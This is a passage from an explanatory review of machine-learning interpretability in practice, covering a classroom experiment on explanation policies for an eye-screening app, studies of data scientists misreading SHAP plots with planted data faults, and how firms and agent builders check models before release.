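For spring 2026, the instructors revised the course to focus more on managing risk and on AI agents, according to Carnegie Mellon University's course page, *Machine Learning in Production* (2026). They kept a lecture on explainability and assigned a podcast about Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models to go with it. A lecture on transparency came two days later, followed by a lab on explanation tools. Explainability was also the subject of one of four individual assignments, which together counted for 35% of the grade. For students with no machine learning experience, the instructors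 recommend Géron's *Hands-On Machine Learning*, which covers interpretability only briefly.

### An app that screens eyes

In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more detailed policy would lead developers to write better explanations. They ran one experiment with 124 students, then added a second with 70 and published a revised paper in January 2026.

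The students came from a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, which the paper doesn't name. Kästner and Nadia Nahar, who co-wrote the paper with others, are both at Carnegie Mellon. Carnegie Mellon University's *Explainability and Interpretability* (2024) told that spring's students that researchers would analyse their homework for a study of "explainability policies and evidence", and gave Nahar as the contact. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the experiments took place in this course, so the 2025 lecture is best treated as an example of this kind of teaching rather than a record of what the participants heard.

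Most participants already had some experience. In the course as a whole, 63% of students had done an internship, research or a job as a data scientist, and 29% had worked in industry as a data scientist or software engineer. Before the assignment, they had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab. The teaching mostly covered technical methods such as LIME. It also briefly covered the pitfalls of explanations and the needs of different readers, using a study of what doctors want to know about an AI system. It didn't cover eye disease or how to talk to patients.

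The assignment was about diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Participants had to imagine a cheap screening device made from a smartphone and a special lens, which nurses or volunteers would use at mobile clinics and in people's homes. Its model takes a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender, and grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The researchers supplied real photographs, invented patient details and a trained model, so participants could concentrate on explaining the model.

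Each participant designed web pages with two kinds of explanation. A global explanation describes the device in general, as a handbook for nurses might. An individual explanation describes one diagnosis, and a patient might see it on the screen. In the first experiment, participants also had to assess whether they had complied with the policy, give evidence, and reflect on the difficulties. The researchers designed the whole task to take about eight hours.

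### Six policies, then one with grades attached

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of six policies, which differed in length and stated purpose.

| Stated purpose | Short policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 people | 20 people |
| Effective collaboration between people and AI | 24 people | 17 people |
| Preserving people's dignity | 26 people | 20 people |

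The short policy was a single sentence requiring plain-language documentation of how the system works, notice that it is in use, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long policy added specific requirements, including evidence of accuracy, the model's limitations, the personal data behind each decision, and a way to report harm. Text for untrained readers had to be at a US eighth-grade reading level, suitable for 13- and 14-year-olds.

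Complying with the policy didn't affect anyone's grade in the first experiment. In the second, a semester later, all 70 participants got nearly the same long policy, and graders marked them on how well they followed it. The researchers also assigned these participants an audience, while the first group had chosen their own.

The researchers then checked the work against nine of the policy's requirements and looked separately for four common failures in the explanations. For part of this scoring, they had a language model redo the labeling, investigated every disagreement, and corrected 92 of the 868 labels. Language models were unreliable at one part, so two people independently scored 40 explanations for it and agreed almost perfectly.

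### Boxes on a photograph

In the first experiment, 98% of individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye photograph. Anchors were the most popular tool, used by 63% of participants. An anchor is a small set of conditions that almost always leads to the same prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For a simple rearrest scorecard, "under 40 with at least five earlier arrests" could be an anchor, because everyone who fits that description gets the same prediction. For a photograph, the software hides different patches and looks for the smallest set of visible patches that keeps the prediction the same.

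If the anchor were a patch of black border outside the eye, an engineer could infer that the model was probably relying on something about the camera. But a patient who sees a box around part of a retina learns almost nothing from it. In nearly half of the individual explanations, participants highlighted areas without explaining what those areas meant.

The global explanations were similarly technical. More than half included a kappa score (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) and a confusion matrix (a table comparing predicted grades with correct ones). Data scientists use both to evaluate a model, but a nurse at a mobile clinic is more likely to ask how often the device misses a sick patient and what to do if the photograph is blurred.

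*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), a short paper on the first experiment, found that 85% of participants used anchors or LIME and 81% reported accuracy results. It also found that 50% compared the model's performance across ages or genders, while the longer paper found that 21% broke results down by age, gender or severity. The longer paper analysed only the global explanations meant for nurses and used a different scoring guide, so both figures may be right. But the gap is large enough that readers shouldn't treat the finer percentages as exact.

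The table below shows how often Abba Omar and colleagues found each type of failure.

| Problem | Individual explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not reasonably interpret it | 7% | About 12% |
| Readers would need machine learning expertise | 86–88% | About 84% in the second experiment |
| Readers would need medical expertise | 22% | Not scored |
| It was mostly about the model | 79% in the second experiment | 24% in the second experiment |

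Some of the worst cases came from misusing the software. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another drew a SHAP chart that listed "image_embedding_973", the label of a number inside the network, among the reasons for the diagnosis. These failures were fairly rare, and much more often participants used the tool properly but wrote for another data scientist.

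### Only four passed the reading test

Only four individual explanations met the required reading level, and no participant met it in both kinds of explanation. The researchers measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

These examples show how it works.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
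|---|---|---|---|
| The app found signs of eye disease in your left eye. | 11 | 12 | 1.6 |
| The app found signs of diabetic retinopathy in your left eye. | 11 | 18 | 8.0 |
| The highlighted region contributed to the classification of moderate diabetic retinopathy. | 11 | 30 | 20.9 |
| The kappa score is high. | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |

Just naming the disease uses up the whole allowance, so the test is rather harsh on medical writing. It is also too lenient on short jargon. It rates the last sentence as readable by a six-year-old, but hardly any patient would understand it. So neither a pass nor a narrow fail proves whether a patient could follow an explanation.

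Almost every participant reported difficulty with plain language, and one argued that it conflicts with the complexity of machine learning. That would be a good argument if patients needed to understand the model's calculations. But a page for a patient could be as simple as this:

> A computer program checked the photo of your left eye and found signs of damage from diabetes. The program can be wrong, so an eye doctor should check the result. The program used the photo, your age and your gender. Its makers trained it on photos that eye doctors had graded.

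This scores about 4. It tells the patient that a program was involved, what the program found, what data it used and who else will look at the result, as the long policy required. None of this information came from SHAP, LIME or anchors. The text still needs a phone number for complaints, and only patients could confirm that it is clear.

There is also reason to think patients would prefer something like this. Abba Omar and colleagues report that, when researchers ask, people who use such systems tend not to want detailed technical explanations and care more about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether outsiders have checked it. Yet even in the second experiment, where compliance affected their grades, only 20% of participants met the requirement about personal data.

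### What the policies changed

The researchers had expected longer policies to produce better explanations, and different purposes to produce different explanations. But length made little difference in the first experiment, and they couldn't detect any effect of purpose. Participants seem to have written down what they already knew how to produce. They usually reported the model's accuracy, whether or not their policy required it, and rarely identified the organisation responsible, although even the shortest policy required that.

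Tjaden did find some effects of length. People with the long policy were more likely to address its specific requirements, while people with the short one did slightly better on the general ones. Only the long policy asked for evidence that the explanation served its purpose, yet 58% of people with the short policy claimed that theirs did, compared with 28% of people with the long one. Tjaden suggests that the purpose may get lost in a long list. Being asked for evidence may also have made people notice that they had none.

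A comparison of all 67 people who had a short policy with all 57 who had a long one could easily miss a real difference of 15 percentage points, and some of the analyses used fewer people. The results are good evidence against a dramatic improvement but weaker evidence against a modest one.

Grading made more difference. Compliance with almost every requirement rose in the second experiment, and more participants mentioned the model's limits, how to take a usable photograph or what a patient should do next. But only 47% explained how to report harm, as required, and some of the others encouraged readers to report problems without saying where. The share of individual explanations that required machine learning expertise fell only slightly, from 87.7% to 85.7%.

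These participants belonged to a different class and were told whom to write for, so grading may not explain the whole improvement. But the researchers left the requirement to identify the responsible organisation out of the second policy, and compliance with it didn't significantly change. If the second class had simply been more diligent, compliance with that requirement would probably have improved too.

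The pattern is understandable, because a grader can easily check whether a page has a section on limitations, but a rule that makes the section useful to a nurse is much harder to write.

### Participants who thought they had complied

In the first experiment, participants often claimed to have met requirements they had not met. Of the 31 people who offered evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, the researchers agreed with two. One of the others called the language "very plain and accessible" partly because it explained what a confusion matrix was. The researchers found no credible evidence of reading level, such as a score from a free online checker, and participants rarely recognised that they might need to test an explanation on users.

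Some also thought that writing wasn't their job. One complained that engineers should spend "more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". But in this assignment the explanation was part of the system, because a patient who misunderstands the result may not go to an eye doctor, even if the model is accurate.

The researchers' judgements also have limits. No nurses or patients read the explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that interviewing people who make and use real screening devices may have made them harsher than an average user. Existing products don't set a high standard either. The paper includes an example of the limited explanations that come with a commercial device. Even without testing, though, it is clear that a list of pixel values is useless to patients.

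### What the experiments can't show about teaching

Participants had learned methods that engineers mostly use for debugging, and then gave the output of those methods to patients. The teaching may be to blame. Tjaden suggests they may have chosen anchors and LIME because they had met them before.

But the experiments varied the policy while giving everyone much the same lectures, readings and lab, and there was no untrained group. Without the lectures, the share of explanations requiring expertise might have been higher, or the same. The results therefore can't show whether the teaching helped, or whether a debugging framing led participants to write for other engineers. They do show that this amount of mostly technical teaching was not enough for most participants to do this task well.

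An experiment on teaching would be easy to design. A lecturer could randomly assign half of a class to spend the 80-minute lab interviewing a nurse, while the other half practised with the software as usual. Both halves would then do the same assignment, and patients would try to explain each page back without knowing which half had written it. A large difference in how well the patients did would be direct evidence that teaching matters.

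The results also may not apply to experienced engineers. Engineers at a medical company would probably know more about the disease and could ask a doctor. But the students had studied interpretability recently, and many working engineers have not.

### Train the engineers, or bring in a designer

Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that policy alone won't fix the problem and that engineers need different training. They borrow partly from how writing is taught. Students would list what an explanation has to achieve, notice where those aims conflict, write a draft and revise it after criticism. A lecturer could assign students different readers to write for and compare the results in class, or ask them to defend their choice of method, for example by explaining what SHAP does for their reader.

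They also borrow from medical training, where students practise asking questions and explaining a diagnosis with "standardized patients", people who follow a script. Engineering students could interview patients, observe a clinic or at least try their explanations on a chatbot playing a patient. The chatbot would be cheap and would probably flag jargon like "confusion matrix", but it could not replace practice with a worried person who has poor eyesight.

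An obvious reply is that engineers shouldn't do this work alone. A medical device company can employ designers who know how to write for the public and doctors who know what patients need to hear. The participants had eight hours and no designers or doctors to work with. On this view, the experiments show what happens when a company gives a job to the wrong people, and a few more lectures would not make engineers good medical writers.

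This reply is largely right about who should write the final page. But somebody still has to tell the designer what the model can and can't do, and that the highlighted patch is not a picture of the disease. Engineers also have to realise they need help. Most participants were satisfied with explanations the researchers considered unusable, and an engineer who thinks the page is clear has no reason to call a designer. A few participants did write for patients or nurses after the same training, so the task was possible.

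An earlier project by some of the same researchers supports both sides. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024), Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues had a sociology student and a computer science student spend ten weeks writing a policy on explanations. Each week one student drafted rules, the other tried to comply with them or get around them, and the team discussed the result. The students produced many poor explanations at first but improved with repeated criticism, and the team came to see studies with real people as an important form of evidence. With only two students and a lot of supervision, the project can't show whether the improvement came from the practice, the feedback or the mix of expertise.

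Courses and companies could adopt that last idea without waiting for better research. Before releasing the screening app, its makers could show the results page to a few patients and ask each one what it means and what they should do next. Engineers can run this test even if they don't write well, and claiming that the language is plain isn't enough to pass it.

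## How data scientists use explanations to judge a model

When researchers gave data scientists explanations of an unfamiliar model and watched them work, many accepted whatever the plots showed, including the effects of faults that the researchers had planted in the data. This happened even though data scientists should be the easiest people to explain a model to, since they already know concepts such as features.

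### Six problems in an income model

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their everyday work. They then built those problems into a test for 11 participants, also from a large technology company.

Each participant got a notebook containing US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and plots explaining the model. Five people worked with SHAP, and the other six had an explainable boosting machine, a readable model built from curves. Both models were right about 90% of the time on test data. Everyone also got a printed tutorial based on the tools' introductory pages, so they had roughly the information an engineer would find when trying out a new package.

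| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of people earning over $50,000, the researchers replaced age with 38, the average | 4 |
| Old data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate kinds of job | 1 |
| Redundant columns | Education appeared twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
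| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Too few cases | A question asked for improvements based on 20 people the model got wrong | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, by the researchers' count (the numbers in the table come to slightly more). Even that average overstates how useful the plots were. People can doubt a model built on 1994 salaries without seeing a SHAP plot, and the right response to the 20 mistakes was to recognise that they were too few to learn much from. The other four problems were faults in how the data was recorded. The 11 participants had 44 chances to notice one of these faults, four each, and did so 11 times.

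Kaur and colleagues also marked generously. They asked a question about each affected feature and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing. Seven of the 11 participants still raised no concern when asked how age related to income. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

One person saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded, "All's good!" Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

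### What a careful reader does about age 38

The age fault is based on a common shortcut. Many kinds of model can't handle empty cells, so engineers fill the gaps in a column with its average. Kaur and colleagues filled in the average age only for high earners, which made the fault more damaging.

In an example with invented numbers, the data covers 10,000 people, 2,500 of them high earners, and the researchers change the ages of 250 of those high earners to 38. Another 250 people are recorded at each age from 37 to 39, and 30% of them are high earners.

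| Recorded age | People | High earners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| 38 | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| 39 | 250 | 75 | 30% |

The model learns that 38-year-olds are more than twice as likely to be high earners as people a year older or younger. A SHAP plot for age will have a spike at 38, which faithfully reflects how the model works. The participant's statistical test could agree with SHAP because both used the same damaged data.

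A careful reader could trace the cause in a few steps:

1. Ask whether the spike is plausible. People's earnings don't normally jump for one year and fall back on their next birthday.
2. Count the people recorded at each age. There are twice as many at 38 as at 37 or 39.
3. Compare 38 with the column's average. A spike exactly at the average suggests that somebody filled in missing values.
4. Go back to the original records and see whose ages were missing. Here they all belong to high earners, so a missing age gives away the answer.
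5. Change some 37-year-olds' ages to 38 and rerun the model. If their predicted chance of high earnings jumps, the model will also misjudge real people who are 38.

Data scientists need the explanation only for the first step. The rest is ordinary data work, which a tutorial on reading SHAP plots may not cover.

The best repair is to recover the real ages. If that is impossible, the engineer can mark them as missing instead of inventing a number. The model will then distinguish real 38-year-olds from people whose age nobody recorded, but it will learn to associate a missing age with high earnings. That might be reasonable if high earners tend to withhold their age, but it would make no sense if the gaps came from an accident with one file. Removing this clue will probably lower the score a little on test data with the same fault, but the lower score would be a better measure of how well the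 model predicts earnings.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a very similar case with real hospital data. The researchers trained an explainable boosting machine to predict deaths in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs get oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous and values near 1,000 are healthy, but the model's risk curve dropped sharply at about 323.

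Doctors often skip this measurement if the patient seems to be getting enough oxygen, so 60% of the values were missing. The average of the rest, 323.6, had been used to fill every gap, and the model learned to associate 323.6 with good health. This hardly reduced its overall accuracy, since most patients with that value really were at low risk, but it could make a patient whose measured ratio was 323 look much safer than they were.

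Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1. They also wrote software that looks for spikes at a column's average, and it flagged 4 of the 13 numerical columns in the hospital data. Two popular, more sophisticated methods of filling gaps did not solve the problem. They gave the healthy patients a variety of low ratios, which distorted the curve over a wider range and left no single spike to notice.

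Coding missing values as a number can also mislead a model. In a set of pneumonia records, 91% of heart rates were missing and coded as zero, mostly because they were normal. The data contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, so the model had no examples to learn from in that range and predicted a raised risk of death there. It would have overestimated the risk for any new patient whose normal heart rate was recorded. Chen and colleagues report that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem, which is a good reason to plot what a model has learned.

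### Ready to deploy

Kaur and colleagues followed their small test with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. The survey used the same data and models, but participants saw saved results instead of working in a notebook. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in some plots so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought the model was more ready than not, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave it a low rating for readiness.

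Those ratings are worrying even when they came from participants who saw the correct names, because the data still contained the planted faults. Some participants relied on the accuracy figures and their own experience. One wrote, "I would deploy it and see if it works." A participant who saw rearranged names thought the charts helped people "infer reasonable things about the model" and gave a sensible explanation about education, marriage and work.

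Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found the same habit while preparing their study of LIME and SHAP, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. In a trial run, people read their own ideas about feature names such as "crime rate" into the explanations, so the researchers replaced the names with labels from F1 to F5 before testing 46 people with data science experience. That was sensible for their experiment, but engineers need the names when they debug a model, because a name is often the only clue that a column leaks the answer.

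In Kaur and colleagues' survey, only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis on a plot explaining one prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half completely misunderstood each axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Some also expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which the tools couldn't do.

Experience seemed to help, as people who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower readiness ratings. So did people who read the plots more accurately. But one person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags".

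These results are a starting point from 2020, when SHAP was about three years old. Participants also faced no consequences for their ratings. An engineer responsible for a release may check more carefully, or may be under pressure from a manager to release the model quickly.

### Would they have done better without the plots?

Everyone in the survey saw explanations, so it couldn't show whether explanations improved or worsened people's judgement. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 119 practitioners, using the same fault at age 38. One group got a model without built-in explanations, along with hints for analysing it. Other groups got ready-made plots or an interactive dashboard.

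People with ready-made plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as the group without them, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The dashboards didn't solve the problem, and people found that they took more effort to use. Kaur and colleagues think people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that a polished plot lets them reach one sooner.

Participants who weren't given explanations could still produce their own, because the hints included code for ranking features by importance and people could write or look up more. Writing code takes time, so the difference in speed is unsurprising. The difference in accuracy suggests that having to produce an explanation may make people look at the data more carefully than receiving one does. In a further analysis, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism, and experience with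 machine learning did not clearly prevent mistakes.

### From the model to the world

One survey participant approved of the income model because it "correctly considers widowed people to be more likely to earn more", reasoning that they may inherit assets. This is a claim about widows rather than the model, and it assumes that the explanation matches the model, that the model has captured the pattern in the data, and that the data is right. At age 38, the first two assumptions hold but the data is wrong, which is enough to produce a false finding about middle-aged people's pay.

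Business researchers are especially prone to this mistake because they often want to know how an input such as price is associated with an outcome such as sales. Some apply SHAP or LIME to an opaque model to find out. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis to test on other data, but it is a poor substitute for the test. For instance, someone who reads only one of the two education scores could report that education matters less than it does.

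Data scientists can also mistake a strong predictor for a cause. Marital status was a strong predictor in the income model, but getting married would not earn anyone a pay rise. SHAP's documentation includes a warning about this by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, among them Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* recommends SHAP for explaining what a model does and diagnosing problems, but cautions against assuming that it also identifies what people should change to get a different outcome.

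### Novices and experts in 2026

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants had a notebook, a tutorial based on SHAP's documentation and a set of SHAP plots. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the plots.

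Novices built their analysis on SHAP. They moved quickly from the data to the plots, studied the colours and axes closely, and went back to the plots before answering questions. One novice compared a single prediction with what they remembered of an earlier plot, that men were more likely to survive than women, and thought the two agreed. In fact, women survived far more often, and checking the survival rates in the data would have exposed the mistake.

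Experts usually started with the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses, then used SHAP to check those hypotheses. They skimmed similar plots, wrote their own code and asked how the software calculated its values. One said that instead of looking at SHAP values, "I would just plot the age distribution." On the 2020 income data, that plot would have shown the cluster of values at age 38.

But several experts were too cautious. When unusual data points or a problem with the model made an explanation look strange, they blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two correctly distinguished SHAP from faults in the data and model, and saw that the plots could help find those faults. An expert who dismisses the spike at 38 as an oddity of SHAP will miss the fault, as will a novice who believes the spike.

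Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to the novices' closer attention to the plots, which is plausible because many of the questions were about reading them. The scores don't show that novices would be better at deciding whether to release a model, which nobody in the study had to do.

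The typical "expert" in the study had less than a year and a half of job experience, and all the participants were between 21 and 30, so the study can't show how someone with 15 years' experience would use SHAP. The researchers first grouped people by their scores on a test of AI knowledge, then adjusted the groups after interviewing them. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the threshold for experts, and one expert had scored below it, so the labels depend a good deal on how people described their work.

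The researchers had to discard their first round of recruits because most of them knew less than their test scores suggested and used generative AI during the sessions. Removing them made sense for a study of individual skill. But engineers at work can also ask a chatbot what a SHAP plot means, and neither the 2020 study nor this one shows whether the chatbot would question age 38 or help to explain it away.

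### What a tutorial could add

The way novices talked is the best evidence here of a link between teaching and practice. Asked how they would approach a new dataset, they listed standard steps, such as checking for missing values, without giving reasons. One began, "It's first going to be pre-processing, right?" Naqvi and colleagues interpreted this as textbook language and habits learned in class, while experts described choices tied to a particular problem.

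That is a reasonable interpretation of what people said, but the researchers didn't compare courses or follow anyone from a course into a job. The experts had studied too, and most people in both groups had a master's degree. The experts may have learned their caution at work, or cautious people may be more likely to become experts.

Neither the 2020 study nor the 2026 one assigned people to different teaching. Everyone using a given tool got the same tutorial, and everyone in the classroom experiment on medical explanations got much the same lectures. After a short, standard tutorial, most of the 2020 participants couldn't say what the plots measured or spot most of the planted faults. This doesn't show that tutorials fail, because participants might have found even fewer faults without them.

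They do strengthen the case for exercises with planted faults. The census data is public and the age fault takes a few lines of code, so a teacher could prepare one in an afternoon. The exercise should also include a strange plot with a good explanation, or students will learn to distrust every spike.

Examples of a model's mistakes may also help. Jalali and colleagues found that people predicted a model's decisions better after seeing explanations of cases it had got wrong, along with counterfactual examples. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that the software could prompt novices to compare a SHAP result with the raw data. Novices in their study became more accurate with complicated plots during sessions of little more than an hour, so reading plots seems quite teachable.

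To test whether this works, researchers could randomly give half of a group the standard tutorial and the other half one with a broken example. Both halves would then examine a new dataset with a different fault, such as a column that leaks the answer. A spike at 38 would be a poor final test, because people who had just learned about one filled-in average might find another without having learned to question anything else.

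## What firms check before release

By 2020, some firms were using explanations to check models before release, and engineers were their main readers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations had used them. Many firms now release products built on language models, which they check in other ways, so these interviews are best read as a record of past practice.

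### Explanations for engineers

Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations in finance, insurance, healthcare, content moderation and face recognition. The explanations went to engineers in five of these uses and to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the rest, but never to the people affected by the predictions.

Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Engineers checked whether the features that most influenced a prediction made sense. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, so they judged whole models from explanations of single cases.

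Organisations mostly relied on subject experts to judge whether an explanation made sense, and many thought it important that explanations stay close to what the experts expected. Expert review is a good way to notice a column that leaks the label, but it fails if a team assumes that the explanation is wrong whenever an expert disagrees with it. Such a team would have dismissed the asthma rule as a bad explanation and kept the pneumonia model.

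Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) and found three roles. Builders make the model, breakers look for faults in it, often using their knowledge of the subject, and consumers use the results. In much of the work, these people compared their ideas of how the model behaved. Explanations helped colleagues trust one another as well as the model, so a plot that changed nothing in the model could still help get it released.

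Both studies mainly reached people who were already interested in interpretability. Hong and colleagues invited people who had dealt with it or had to communicate a model's results. Most of the organisations that told Bhatt and colleagues how they used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. The interviews show what such firms did, but they can't be used to estimate how common those practices were across all firms.

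### Convenience before rigour

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' 2026 survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, debugging was still a far more common goal than compliance. Respondents also said why they chose their methods and how they checked the results.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
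| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| | Studies with users | 11.8% |
| | Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| | Explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |
| | Fitting explanations into the workflow | 38.2% |

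Even so, 26 of the 34 people (76.5%) found explanations at least moderately helpful. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven of those 15 must have found explanations helpful anyway.

Moshkovitz and colleagues claim that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often produce them and then discard them. The survey supports this only partly, because an explanation can help someone understand a model without leading to any change. Its questions were also about a recent project rather than a release. Eight people did not test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, or assumed they were, but it is not known whether those explanations affected a decision to release.

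Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found a similar mix of use and doubt among people who work on text models. They interviewed 15 people, about two-thirds from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both, but 11 considered their methods insufficient for their goals. Their complaints included the resources needed to explain large models, poorly maintained software, unclear legal requirements and the lack of an agreed way to judge an explanation.

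Most of them wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs and win people's trust, though several also mentioned debugging. A consultant said explanations helped "remove the blockage" when clients such as doctors were afraid to adopt a model. Seven people treated explainability as a main requirement, including some working in finance, medicine and the matching of CVs to jobs. Five treated it as an extra feature, and three had not considered it as either.

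Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 people and sought participants with experience in explainable language processing, so it isn't surprising that everyone they interviewed used such methods. The interviews are better evidence that experienced users are dissatisfied than that SHAP and LIME are common.

### Newsrooms without SHAP

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) found much less use of interpretability methods in a study that chose people for the systems they work on, not their interest in explanations. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, they interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff who work on article recommendation software at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. No organisation reported using interpretability algorithms for any purpose, although one participant was unsure and thought that the team's engineers "probably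 use everything".

The engineers debugged mostly by hand. One picked a few users and checked what the model recommended to them. Another looked at what a user had read before and what the most similar users had read. A third converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that colleagues who saw the raw data could tell a high score from a low one.

Three organisations also had dashboards that showed editors what the system was doing, which could expose faults that don't appear in an accuracy score. After arson attacks at a synagogue in New York, one recommender linked the news story to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The model had correctly matched two articles about Jewish people, but the editors objected that the link might be inappropriate. A feature attribution might have shown which words led to the match, but only someone with editorial judgement could tell that it was a mistake.

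An engineer who manually checks five users may miss a problem that affects only others. One participant doubted that the team had a method to catch everything that could go wrong, and wondered whether such a method existed.

### Checklists and bank validation

Engineers had release checklists long before language model products became common. *The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Eric Breck and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests for a machine learning system, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team with subtotals of 6, 5, 7 and 1 scores 1.

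None of the tests requires SHAP or a similar method, but a few relate to interpretability. The team has to check that each feature is useful, that a simpler model would not do as well, and that an engineer can follow the calculation step by step for a single example. As with Géron's neural network, though, a person can follow every step and still not know why the model gave its answer.

Such a list can miss problems like the one in the model that predicted research grants. The model's blank fields would easily have passed the test for useful features, because they predicted the outcome so well. Another test, which compares the features a model receives in training with those it receives in use, could have exposed the problem, but only once new applications arrived with the fields blank.

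Interpretability has had a more definite role in banks. Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before deployment. They saw explanations as a way to judge whether a model was sound, and wanted to test whether small changes in the inputs caused large changes in the output. If a loan score rises from 0.58 to 0.71 when the applicant's income rises from £30,000 to £30,100, the reviewers should ask why.

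But these data scientists worked on teams that did not yet use explanation tools, so they were partly describing what they hoped for. US supervisors have also replaced the guidance the data scientists were following, and interpretability is one option in the new version. One of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, who oversees models at a Canadian financial firm, provides better evidence of actual practice. This person treated explainability as a main requirement and had used decision trees, which people can read directly, to classify text.

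### People, judges and traces

Interpretability is harder to find in the checks on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial, along with 20 case studies based on interviews. The data were collected between April and November 2025. The paper's account of how teams evaluate agents mentions no interpretability method, though some teams may have used one.

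Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation, and they could choose more than one method. Among them, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. In the case studies, every team with a model judge also had human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, reviewers would never see the responses that the judge had approved by mistake.

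Fifteen of the 20 case study teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and engineers compare the results. Feedback can be slow. For example, one agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes may become visible only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait.

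The teams made up for weak tests by limiting what their agents could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, and 68% of those in the survey took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 case studies used a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting the agent plan freely. Most builders wrote their agents' instructions by hand, and the interviewed teams said they preferred methods they could control and interpret. This resembles Rudin's advice, but the engineers apply it to the workflow and instructions around the model, which they can read, while the model itself remains opaque.

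Automated scores often disappointed people who build products on language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had tried automated tests on whole systems. Practitioners often found the traditional measures "bordering on useless". Some of these measures count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer.

| Chatbot's reply | Words shared with the right answer | Correct? |
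|---|---|---|
| There is no fee for early repayment. | 6 of 7 | No |
| You'll pay extra if you repay early. | 1 of 7 | Yes |

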